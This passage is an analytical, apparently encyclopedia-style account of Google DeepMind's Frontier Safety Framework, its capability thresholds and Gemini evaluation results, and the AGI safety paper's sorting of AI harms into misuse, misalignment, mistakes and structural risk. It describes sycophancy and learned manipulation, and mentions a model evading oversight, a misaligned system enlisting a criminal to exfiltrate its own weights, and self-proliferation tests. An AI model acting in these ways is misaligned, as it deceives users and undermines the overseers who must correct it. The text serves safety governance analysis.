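The framework has become less definite over time about what happens when safeguards are missing. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said it would either pause deployment or development if mitigations were not ready, or take additional steps to keep the model from reaching a CCL without them. In version 2.0, it said only that a response plan "may" include a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention pausing development, though they still make adequate security a condition for continuing it. Google can also accept less security than it recommends, for example if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. It acknowledges that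 its assessments will often be partly subjective, and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

### Tracked Capability Levels

Until April 2026, the Framework had formal thresholds only for severe harm. In a note added that month to the post by Flynn and colleagues, Google DeepMind says TCLs are meant to identify and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. There are two TCLs so far. One covers help with CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to use details about its own deployment.

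Reaching a TCL leads to a residual risk assessment and a decision by the governance body, much as with a CCL. But Google does not require a safety case for TCLs, and it has not set alert thresholds or recommended security levels for them. It calls this lighter treatment proportionate.

TCLs lower the bar for severity within domains that already qualified as severe. Help with a smaller chemical attack now has its own threshold. Google has set no TCL for cyberattacks or manipulation, so help with a cyberattack of similar severity has no such threshold. Google says it may add more TCLs as its analysis of threats develops.

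The stealth level also shows that the line between severe and lesser harm can move. Version 3.0 treated the capability as a severe risk, in a CCL with almost the same wording, but version 3.1 treats it as a "significant" one. Google does not explain the change. In practice, Google's rules for it became stricter, because the earlier CCL was only illustrative and set no conditions for release.

A change of wording may matter more for the early social concerns. In version 3.0, Google said it kept looking for other domains where severe risks might arise. In version 3.1, it looks for domains with "significant or severe risks". In principle, a concern could now enter the Framework because of significant harm alone, although the statement of scope still refers to severe risks. Without a definition of "significant", it is hard to predict how easily this could happen. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety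 Framework v3.1*, the outside analysis, similarly criticizes the CBRN levels because they differ only in that one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm, and Google doesn't explain the boundary between the two.

### What a concern needs to qualify

Google has not published a list of conditions for a new CCL, but four follow from the way it derives and tests the existing ones:

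- The harm is severe in scale.
- It depends on a capability that some models have and others lack.
- There is a traceable path from that capability to the harm.
- A developer can test for the capability.

Discrimination in hiring, a form of the first harm on the 2021 list, meets some of these conditions. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, and the model tends to place women below equally qualified men. The path to harm is easy to trace, from an association the model learned in its training text, to the lower rankings, to the interviews and income the women lose. A developer can test for the bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. The test would not cover everything, because the employer writes the instructions and decides whether a person checks the ranking. It would still be simpler than testing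 whether a model could help an amateur build a weapon.

The scale of the harm is harder to judge. One lost interview is far from a severe harm in Google's sense, but a popular tool could process millions of applications. Google does not say whether many small harms can add up to a severe one. It does not rule out slow harm, since it set a CCL for manipulation even though it noted that the damage would develop more slowly.

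Discrimination clearly fails the condition that a harm must depend on a capability. A biased ranking requires only a model that can score text, and models that are weak by current standards could already do that. Every frontier model would have passed a CCL set at that minimum capability years ago, so the CCL could not separate a dangerous new model from its predecessor. The harm depends on how the model tends to behave, and a stronger model may discriminate more or less than a weaker one. Google does consider such tendencies, which it calls propensities, when it assesses the risk of misalignment, but there they help it judge the risk from a model that has already reached a threshold.

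Google measures the harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, but human recruiters and older software can discriminate too. By this measure, a biased hiring tool would add no harm if it replaced an even more biased process, although a woman it wrongly rejected would still have been treated unfairly.

Google leaves cases like this to its wider responsible AI work, which, according to the scope clause, covers "other risks in addition to the severe risks in scope of the Framework". Google DeepMind has almost the same sentence on its website. Neither text specifies which practice deals with which risk, or how much bias would be too much, so the clause isn't evidence of how well Google handles such concerns.

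### The objection from context

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, the 2023 paper with the three layers of evaluation, predates the Framework, but its central argument is also an objection to capability thresholds. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient" because harm also depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and under what circumstances. They trace the habit of testing components in isolation to industries that handled hazardous materials in controlled settings, where engineers could examine how each part might fail and add up the results. They argue that this method works poorly when people and software interact freely.

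The objection applies to many developers besides Google. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers with published policies and lists capability thresholds among the elements those policies share.

If context matters this much, a model may cross a threshold and do little damage because few people attempt misuse or because defences hold. Another model may stay below every threshold and still do serious damage because of where people use it. Google DeepMind acknowledged the first possibility in version 2.0, where it described its CCLs as conservative and said it was "not clear to what extent" they might translate into real harm. Later versions do not repeat this acknowledgement.

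Under version 3.1, Google considers context at several points. The CBRN threshold refers to users with low to medium resources and to reference scenarios. In the residual risk assessment, Google may consider how widely it plans to release the model, because a small private release can be much less risky than a public one. It may also consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models and how serious the incidents were. After release, Google may revise the assessment or the safety case based on what it finds through monitoring, and important changes to a safety case go back to the governance body.

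Some of this reasoning concerns society as a whole. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach the cyber threshold, partly because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone stole the weights. It makes a similar argument about social defences against manipulation. Weidinger and colleagues would place these effects in their outermost layer of evaluation, but they would want evidence, which the Framework doesn't present.

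The reply works fairly well against false alarms, because Google can ask after a capability test raises a warning whether the planned release would make harm more likely. The reply does much less about harm from models below the thresholds, because the residual risk assessment begins only when a model has reached a TCL or CCL. A hiring tool built on a less capable model would not receive this assessment, whatever its effects on applicants. Monitoring after release might reveal those effects, but the incidents Google mentions when discussing monitoring are related to its frontier safety domains.

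Context can also make the conditions for release easier to meet. If another company's public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That can be correct for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, none has much reason to improve its safeguards. Google seems aware of this problem, since it says in the same document that some mitigations will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

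### Outside assessments of version 3.1

A GovAI team member wrote the outside analysis cited above in a personal capacity. GovAI is an AI governance research organisation. The analysis is favourable overall and recommends that other companies consider something like TCLs. It also approves of the higher security standard for misuse, which now covers insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It likewise approves of keeping everything in one document, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a separate framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

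*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the Framework mainly on accountability. The governance section is a single paragraph, in which Google says that responsibilities are "clearly defined" but does not define them. The paper lists what is missing: who makes which decision, who can block a release, how escalation works, and what happens when internal teams disagree. The Framework has become vaguer on this point, since version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan and version 3.1 names none. One of the three, the AGI Safety Council, was also supposed to periodically review the Framework's implementation.

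The Framework allows Google to involve external experts "as needed", but it also does not specify when Google would do so or what information the experts would receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has committed to external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on independent external testing for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation, but the Framework does not require Google to do the same for its next model.

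According to the analysis, the stealth level also needs a better definition because it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached it. This makes the final judgment more important. In an October 2026 discussion of Gemini 4 Argon, the blogger thezvi wrote that the major laboratories increasingly rely on such judgments, running many tests and then judging the results as a whole. He thinks this can work at a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely at one that only wants to appear safe. He considers the laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but says none of the laboratories is willing to commit to anything.

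## Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk, applied to the 21 risks of 2021

The Framework sets no threshold for a biased hiring tool, because the harm doesn't depend on a new capability. The tool does fit the classification in the AGI safety paper, where Shah and colleagues sort harms by who intends them or knows about them. Their classification can be used to name a likely cause for each of the 21 risks of 2021, but the paper develops remedies for only two of its four causes, and only for very large harms.

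### The four causes

Shah and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm, against the intent of the developer.
- **Mistake:** an AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend.
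- **Structural risk:** harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

Google DeepMind (2025) used the word "accidents" for mistakes when it announced the paper.

Some of these terms are broader than they look. A "user" is anyone who asks the system for something, modifies it or deploys it, so a company that builds a product on another company's model can be a user. A system causes harm "knowingly" if there is an "intrinsic reason" for the harm that its designers would not endorse. This does not require conscious awareness. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, which means it must be present in the system or its training process. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier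 that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system cannot put it into words.

An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Shah and colleagues give the example of a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral. Nobody had told the system about the funeral, so the harm is a mistake.

Mistakes and structural risks differ in timescale. The outputs that make up a mistake occur over a period short enough that the surrounding society stays roughly the same. Structural harms develop slowly, which in principle leaves plenty of time to counteract them. In their longer discussion, Shah and colleagues add that no human or AI intends a structural harm. Their short definition omits this condition, which matters for some of the cases below.

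Each cause calls for its own kind of mitigation:

| Cause | Who intends or knows of the harm | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | Refusal training, monitoring, restricted access, protection of model weights |
| Misalignment | The AI system | Better oversight during training; treating the system like an untrusted employee |
| Mistake | Nobody | More capable systems, checks on actions before they take effect, gradual release, no use where stakes are extreme |
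| Structural risk | Nobody | New norms and institutions |

Checking users' identities, for instance, does nothing about a system that gives bad advice because it lacks a patient's records.

Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, combining misalignment with misuse. In the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked how the definitions fit together, and Albanie, a co-author, named AI suffering as a risk the paper leaves out. The paper does, however, include possible AI consciousness and the ethical questions it would raise among its examples of structural risks.

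### Severe harm, and the link to the Framework

The paper covers only misuse and misalignment in detail. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent severe ones, and structural risks because each tends to need its own solution.

They also limit the paper to incidents that significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold open, saying society, not Google DeepMind, should decide it, but they exclude any harm that happens regularly. A self-driving car crash doesn't qualify, for example, because fatal crashes of ordinary cars are common. For lesser risks they mostly recommend "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a system in stages, watches for problems, and adds stricter safeguards once it knows what goes wrong.

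Much of the 2021 list falls below this bar. Stereotyped or false answers are common, and few of them could harm humanity as a whole. But Shah and colleagues say that their definitions of the four causes apply to harms from AI in general, so it is reasonable to apply them to the 2021 list. Giving a harm a label such as "misalignment" does not, however, mean that the paper offers a plan for it.

Google cites the paper twice in version 3.1 of the Framework. A footnote to the safeguards against misuse refers to section 5, on misuse. The safeguards for machine learning R&D and misalignment include auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can act on, and their footnote refers to section 6, on misalignment.

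Neither footnote refers to section 4, where the paper defines the four causes. Google's framework has its own definition of misuse, in which "threat actors" use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, and it does not mention the developer's intent. The framework mentions structural risks only as something that AI capable of accelerating AI research could make worse, and it has no domain for mistakes. The citations are good evidence that the two documents share safeguards, but weaker evidence that Google adopted the whole four-part scheme.

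### The 21 risks by cause and coverage

The placements in the next table are an interpretation. Each cause is based on how Weidinger and colleagues described the harm in 2021, assuming that the model's developer means well. Where a harm could have several causes, the table lists the one that best fits the main explanation or example they gave.

Coverage in the table means how much of each entry's subject falls within the four risk domains in version 3.1. "Fully" would mean all of it, and "partly" means some of it. Coverage does not depend on scale, so the entry on scams is partly covered even though a small scam would not reach a threshold.

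| Risk in 2021 | Most likely cause | Reason | Covered by a Framework domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Misalignment | The model learned to treat groups differently from biased text | No |
| Exclusionary norms | Misalignment | The model learned the norms from its training text | No |
| Toxic language | Misalignment | The model reproduces abuse that its developer does not want | No |
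| Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Mistake | The model lacks ability where training text is scarce | No |
| Leaking private information | Misalignment | The model stored the information in training and repeats it | No |
| Correctly inferring private information | Misuse | Someone uses the model to find out about another person | No |
| Leaking or correctly inferring other sensitive information | Misuse | Someone looks for secrets or security flaws to exploit | Partly (cyber) |
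| Spreading false or misleading information | Mistake | The model does not reliably distinguish likely statements from true ones | No |
| Material harm from bad information | Mistake | The model lacks expert knowledge or facts about the user | No |
| Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Mistake | The model has a poor grasp of ethical concepts | No |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Misuse | Someone requests false content in order to mislead people | Partly (manipulation) |
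| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Misuse | Someone uses the model to deceive a victim | Partly (manipulation) |
| Code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use | Misuse | Someone requests harmful code | Partly (cyber) |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Misuse | Someone uses the model to search for dissent | No |
| Overreliance or unsafe use | Structural risk | Human-like products and people's habits of trust build up reliance over time | No |
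| Exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation | Misalignment | The system learns to manipulate as a way of reaching its objective | Partly (manipulation) |
| Stereotypes through an assistant's gender or ethnicity | Structural risk | Many companies present their assistants as female | No |
| Environmental harm from operating models | Structural risk | Energy and water use depend on demand across the whole industry | No |
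| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Structural risk | Many employers automate tasks independently | No |
| Undermining creative economies | Structural risk | Cheap substitutes from many sources compete with human work | No |
| Unequal access to benefits | Structural risk | Hardware, internet access and skills are unevenly distributed | No |

By this count, six risks are misuse, five are misalignment, four are mistakes and six are structural. The Framework's domains partly cover five of the 21 risks and do not cover the other 16.

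The entry on code for cyberattacks and weapons is only a partial match. The cyber domain covers malware, but no domain covers code for autonomous weapon systems, which the entry also includes. The entry no longer mentions weapons in the 2022 conference version, so a comparison based on that version has one full match.

Sensitive information is a partial match for a similar reason. Weidinger and colleagues noted that the training data of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, included online discussions about code, which may mention security flaws. A model that reveals such flaws could help with a cyberattack. But the entry also includes military and business secrets, a politician's openness to bribes, and factual answers to questions about suicide methods, none of which belongs to the cyber domain.

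The other three partial matches depend on the manipulation threshold, which describes a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". Personalised disinformation delivered in conversation and a chatbot that gradually wins a victim's trust both fit that description. Mass-produced fake comments don't, because their readers never interact with the model. This omission would have seemed large in 2021, when Weidinger and colleagues thought that false majority opinions were arguably the greatest disinformation risk. They cited the automated submissions that overwhelmed a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation.

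Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse by a threat actor. The 2021 risk of an assistant manipulating its own user involves the same capability, but it also covers a system that might learn to manipulate without anyone asking it to.

The Framework partly covers four of the six misuse risks, one of the five misalignment risks, and none of the ten mistakes and structural risks. Although it has a misalignment domain, the threshold there is for models capable of evading oversight and undermining human control, which is much narrower than the paper's definition of misalignment. Neither this domain nor the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons matches any risk on the 2021 list, so the five partial matches all come from the cyber and manipulation domains.

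Some of the causes are open to dispute. Lower performance in some languages looks like a mistake in a single model, but Weidinger and colleagues also explain it by commercial incentives, which are a structural cause. Javanese had more than 80 million speakers, and nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. Leaking an address may be a mistake if the model can't distinguish a private address from a shop's.

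Overreliance is even harder to classify. A single developer could make its chatbot seem less human, so the short definition of structural risk doesn't quite fit. The longer discussion fits better, because the harm is slow and unintended, and Shah and colleagues list AI companions that distract people from real relationships as an example of structural risk. Reclassifying any of these entries would change the counts by cause but not the counts for coverage, which depend only on each domain's subject.

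### Wrong medical advice

In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and the model replies that the user is probably just hungover. These are symptoms of an aneurysm, which needs emergency care.

The bad advice is a mistake if the model never learned what these symptoms mean in combination, or if it has the medical knowledge but lacks a crucial fact about the patient. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so a system that reads only the digital records may decide badly. A developer can respond by improving the model's medical training, giving it better information, or keeping it out of diagnosis.

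Now suppose the model correctly names an aneurysm when the same symptoms appear in an exam question. But in conversation, the user mentions having drunk a lot the night before, and the model agrees that it must be a hangover, because the people who rated its answers during training preferred answers that matched their own views. Shah and colleagues class this behavior, called sycophancy, as misalignment. They cite an experiment in which a model's assessment of an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time.

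More medical training would not help this model much, since it already has the knowledge. Its developer would need to change the feedback that rewards agreement. One proposal in the paper is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge notices errors they would otherwise miss.

The user receives the same wrong answer either way, so an incident report that records only the conversation would not be enough to tell the cases apart. Someone has to examine the model, for example by asking the question in neutral terms or by using a probe to check whether the correct diagnosis is present in its internal activity.

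The distinction between misalignment and mistakes is less clear when training data is poor. A model might give a wrong dose because it learned that dose from an unreliable website. Shah and colleagues count incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons for harm, which suggests misalignment. But when an AI system takes seriously a sarcastic suggestion to put glue on pizza, they class this as a mistake. The table follows the pizza example because otherwise many false statements by language models would count as misalignment.

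The classification can also change as models improve. In 2021, models often gave bad advice because they lacked the relevant knowledge. A more capable model is more likely to have it, so when it still gives bad advice, misalignment becomes the more plausible explanation. That would move some of the 2021 misinformation harms into misalignment, a category the AGI safety paper does have a plan for, provided they were severe enough.

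### A biased hiring tool

Weidinger and colleagues describe how Amazon researchers tried to build a tool that ranked job applicants by their CVs. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The developers corrected this, but the tool still favoured men because it had learned from the company's past hiring decisions. Amazon had too little data on successful female applicants to retrain it, and abandoned the project.

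Under the AGI safety paper's definitions, this is misalignment. Shah and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a decision system rejects a disproportionate share of loan applications from minority groups. They suggest this may happen because part of the model changes its evaluation based on the applicant's protected status. That factor is inside the model and the developers would not endorse it, so the system counts as causing the harm "knowingly".

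That stretches the ordinary meaning of "misalignment". The paper's overview of the four causes describes misalignment as a situation in which the AI is an adversary, and a program that scores CVs isn't one. Shah and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by comparing such factors to a person's unconscious biases, which affect decisions even though the person may be unable to explain them. The comparison is useful for choosing a remedy, since in both cases it helps to find out what really drives the decision. It is less useful for judging danger, because a biased scoring program does not hide its behaviour or resist correction.

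The cause depends on the circumstances. If an employer tells a general-purpose model to reject women, against its developer's rules, the employer is misusing the model. If a tool marks down an applicant for a two-year gap in employment and has no information showing that she was ill, the low score is a mistake. If many employers rely on similar tools and the same people are rejected everywhere, part of the harm is structural, because no single employer could prevent it by changing its own tool.

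Even if the Amazon tool were called misaligned, the Framework would not cover it, because a program can rank CVs unfairly without stealth or situational awareness. The severity limit in the AGI safety paper would probably exclude it too.

### A personalised scam

In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a scammer who wants Susan's bank details asks a model to write to her in the name of a relative. The model complies with a friendly message about sharing the cost of a birthday present. This is misuse because the user intends the harm and the developer does not.

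It may also be misalignment. As Filan pointed out in the interview, a model that knowingly does something bad at a user's request meets both definitions. If the developer trained the model to refuse scams, and the model recognises this one but writes the message anyway, it is knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Albanie agreed that the categories overlap and said they are mainly useful for organising mitigations.

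By that standard, misuse is the more useful label here. The developer can look for suspicious patterns across the scammer's requests, close the account, and make the model harder to trick. Some of these measures involve further training, so they overlap with work on misalignment, but the developer has to design them for a person who keeps trying new approaches.

The scammer could also hide the purpose and ask for a warm message to a cousin about a birthday present. The model then cannot recognise the scam. Shah and colleagues do not count a case as a mistake if the user intended the harm, even though this one resembles a mistake in that the model lacks the relevant information. Refusal training helps little with such a request, because the text is harmless in most contexts. Weidinger and colleagues similarly observed in 2021 that the same prompt to imitate somebody's style can serve entertainment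 or fraud, and that telling them apart may take detailed knowledge of the context.

A careful scammer might also use one company's model to collect facts about Susan's family and another's to write the message, so that neither company would see the whole scam. Albanie told Filan that the paper's approach does not explicitly handle harm that builds up across several actors or developers.

### Harm the developer intends

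One of the 21 risks listed in 2021 was that a chatbot might exploit its users' trust to obtain private information. In Weidinger and colleagues' example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they are feeling. They cite a study in which people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. A chatbot could in theory also steer the conversation towards topics that reveal more.

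A company could also build such a chatbot on purpose. It could train its own model to seem like a friend and reward it for every personal detail it obtains. The company could then sell those details to advertisers, and the model would be doing what the company wants.

None of the four definitions covers a developer who intends its users to lose privacy, because all four assume a developer who does not want the harm. The case is not misuse, because the users are victims and do not want to harm anyone. It is not misalignment, because the model is not acting against its developer's intent. It is not a mistake, because a mistake requires consequences that the developer did not intend. Structural risk, in the longer discussion by Shah and colleagues, covers only harms that no human or AI intends.

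Some versions of the case can count as misuse, depending on which developer is meant. If the company built its chatbot on another laboratory's model, it is a user of that model, because a "user" in the paper's sense can be someone who modifies or deploys a system. The company is misusing the model if the laboratory objects, and the laboratory could respond by cutting off its access. Weidinger and colleagues similarly named product developers, as well as users, among the people who might try to cause harm with a language model.

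This solution fails if the laboratory approves of the product or makes it itself, because safeguards that the laboratory controls offer little protection against its own decisions. Many AI companies, including Google, develop both models and consumer products.

Structural risk is the other candidate. Companies that rely on advertising compete for personal data, and one that collects less may lose revenue to less scrupulous rivals. If one company withdrew its chatbot, users might move to another. The practice as a whole therefore meets the short definition, because changing one company's behaviour would not prevent it. An individual chatbot does not, because redesigning it would stop the harm it does to its own users. The longer discussion raises a further difficulty, because each company intends to collect the data, even if none intends the overall loss of privacy.

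The most consistent reading is that the spread of such products is a structural risk, but that the four areas do not cover a single such product on its own. Shah and colleagues never claimed that the areas were exhaustive, and the gap is understandable in a developer's plan for making its own systems safe. The 2021 taxonomy could include the case more easily because it grouped this risk by how people interact with the product, regardless of who was at fault. The 2024 report on AI assistants went further and treated an assistant that serves its developer at the user's expense as misaligned.

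The gap also affects other entries on the 2021 list. A company may give its assistant a submissive female persona because it expects customers to like it, or design a product to imitate living writers. A government may develop its own model to find critics, which makes the developer and the censor the same. Weidinger and colleagues suggested asking whether such applications would cause harm even when the technology performs with high accuracy. They thought the answer could call some surveillance tools into question entirely. Better oversight of the model would not remove this kind of harm, and could even make the tool more effective. Preventing it depends on people who can overrule the developer, such as legislators, regulators and courts, or on the company deciding not to build the product.

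## Malicious use: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and surveillance

Weapons and cyberattacks shared one short entry in the 2021 taxonomy, and each now has its own domain in the Frontier Safety Framework. Disinformation, fraud and surveillance each had a longer entry, but Google addresses them mainly through usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with its models.

### From code for weapons to biological weapons

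Weidinger and colleagues stated the problem of cyberattacks and weapons in only three sentences. They wrote that coding tools still needed human correction but might come to need less and less of it to produce simple working programs. Someone could then use such a tool to write malware or code for weapon systems. Their example is a request for a program to break into the Panama Canal Authority's computers. As evidence, they cited a coding assistant based on GPT-3, whose developers thought such tools might make it cheaper to write malware that keeps changing to escape detection.

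Biological weapons entered DeepMind's published work through a different line of research, on AI safety and governance, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. Its co-authors included people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 taxonomy.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to find out whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion and "weapons acquisition", which included helping someone build a biological weapon. Their examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 3.1 of the Framework has no comparable figures.

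When the ethics researchers revised their harm areas in October 2023, they included a new biological hazard as an example of dangerous information. By that standard, a model already fails if it repeats a hazardous passage from a textbook. The Framework treats the same danger as a capability, so the test is whether the model lets people do something they could not otherwise do. This added ability is called "uplift".

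### What "uplift" means in the thresholds

Uplift is the improvement in a person's chance of success, or the reduction in the cost, when the person has the model's help. Google uses the term in all three of its current thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks:

| Threshold | What the model does |
|---|---|
| CBRN, critical level | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
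| CBRN, tracked level | Gives the same actors uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
| Cyber, critical level | Gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

An impressive answer from a model may provide little uplift if it helps with only one stage of an attack. Suppose an attack has two difficult stages, and an amateur working alone has a 10% chance of completing the first and a 1% chance of completing the second. The chance of completing both is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. If a model raises the first figure to 50% but doesn't help with the second, the overall chance rises to five in a thousand. That is five times as high but still small, because the second stage is as hard as before. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success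 would do.

The CBRN thresholds specify whom the model would be helping. A model helps a small group more than it helps a government weapons programme, which already has trained scientists. That distinction also affects how well Google thinks it must protect the model's weights. A leak could be very damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but Google thinks the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

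The cyber threshold does not specify an attacker. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading malware. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final action, and asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Under this approach, a model can provide uplift to experts as well as amateurs by making their work cheaper.

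Such estimates are better grounded for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because there are many past cyberattacks to study. For CBRN scenarios, Google used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment, and called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". It used them mainly to decide which scenarios to examine first.

### Test results from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3 Pro

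The first published results predate the Framework. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (an AI system's ability to copy itself and acquire resources) and self-reasoning. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Tests for CBRN risks were still in development. Later Gemini models are far more capable, so these results are now only of historical interest.

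Models in the next generations reached alert thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that uses more computing time on each answer, did so for both cyberattacks and CBRN. At first Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not.

Gemini 3 Pro followed in November 2025. Google found that it had reached neither critical level, though it again reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. For CBRN risks, Google combined several kinds of evidence:

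- Multiple-choice questions tested scientific knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be sufficient for an attack. Scores improved significantly on one external set of biology questions, but not on another about solving problems in virology laboratories.
- Open-ended questions covered attackers with different aims, equipment and resources. The answers were generally accurate, but they contained little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail such attackers would need.
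- Specialists played the part of an attacker and compared the model's help with what they could find online. The main benefit was time saved.
- Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that technically trained users might save time, while less trained users gained little and were sometimes worse off.

Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Novices did laboratory work related to a biological threat, some with language models and others with only the internet. The trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it tested whether people had the practical skill to carry out instructions, which written tests can't measure.

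Another comparison of novices, described by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, found more benefit from language models, though on knowledge tasks. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave participants eight sets of biosecurity tasks, with either language models or internet access alone. The models helped, but novices using them were still quite ineffective, and results varied between disciplines. This is compatible with Google's conclusion, because someone can get better at such tasks without becoming able to carry out an attack.

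Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reviewed the practices of eight AI developers and was more sceptical about testing in general. Public sets of test questions were the most common method, and models had quickly reached very high scores on all of them. Even questions written to test practical laboratory skill missed much of the complexity of real work, so high scores were hard to interpret. A low score is more informative, because a model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to help much.

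The cyber tests have a similar problem. Google's first set contained 50 exercises, 12 of them hard, in skills such as finding information about a target and remaining hidden. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard ones and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each exercise and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is cautious because an attacker can also try repeatedly. Google then used 13 harder exercises that each simulated a complete attack, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none. Scores near the maximum on one set and at zero on the other could not show precisely how far the model was from the critical level, so specialists reviewed the results and decided whether it had reached that level.

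Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN, although the earlier Deep Think had. The newer model did not necessarily know less, since Google had also revised its assessments under version 3.0 of the Framework to estimate additional real-world harm more directly. It described the new threshold as better calibrated. Google had good reason for the change, since knowledge alone may provide little uplift, but the change coincided with a more favourable result and makes the two results hard to compare. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place anyway.

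Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model in the series, was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. It reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026, Google DeepMind said that no model had yet reached a critical level. Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, told the news site Axios that if a model reached one without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She was speaking at the launch of a programme to defend against biological threats. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes one of the programme's projects, which would adapt the company's watermarking technology so that firms that make DNA to order could recognise potentially risky sequences designed by AI. This check would work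 outside the model, at a point where an attacker needs physical material.

In the summary that thezvi quotes from that autumn, however, Google reported "a significant step up in capability" in its frontier safety domains for Gemini 4 Argon. The company could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological risks.

The Argon summary's "approaching" is a weaker claim than "cannot rule out being at the CCL", the wording Google used for doubtful cases in 2025 and initially applied to Deep Think. "Unmitigated" means that the finding concerns the model's capabilities without safeguards, although most users get the model with them. It is therefore wrong to say that Argon crossed both thresholds, but Google was less certain that it remained safely below them than it had been about Gemini 3 Pro.

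Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On 30 September it gave trusted cyber defenders access through the Fairwind Program, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model to hunt security bugs?* reports. Argon can find and repair software flaws without human help, and the same skill could help an attacker find flaws to exploit. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google planned to remove the cyber safeguards for trusted defenders and its own teams so that they could use the model's full ability. Google released the model more widely on 13 October, to paying developers, businesses and subscribers, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding, robotics and enterprise AI* (2026). On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety and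 security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Google uses refusal training, takes action against accounts and filters Argon's training data. While the model is in use, separate programs check for misuse, some by examining its internal activity or written reasoning. thezvi wanted more detail, but Google keeps much of it vague to protect trade secrets.

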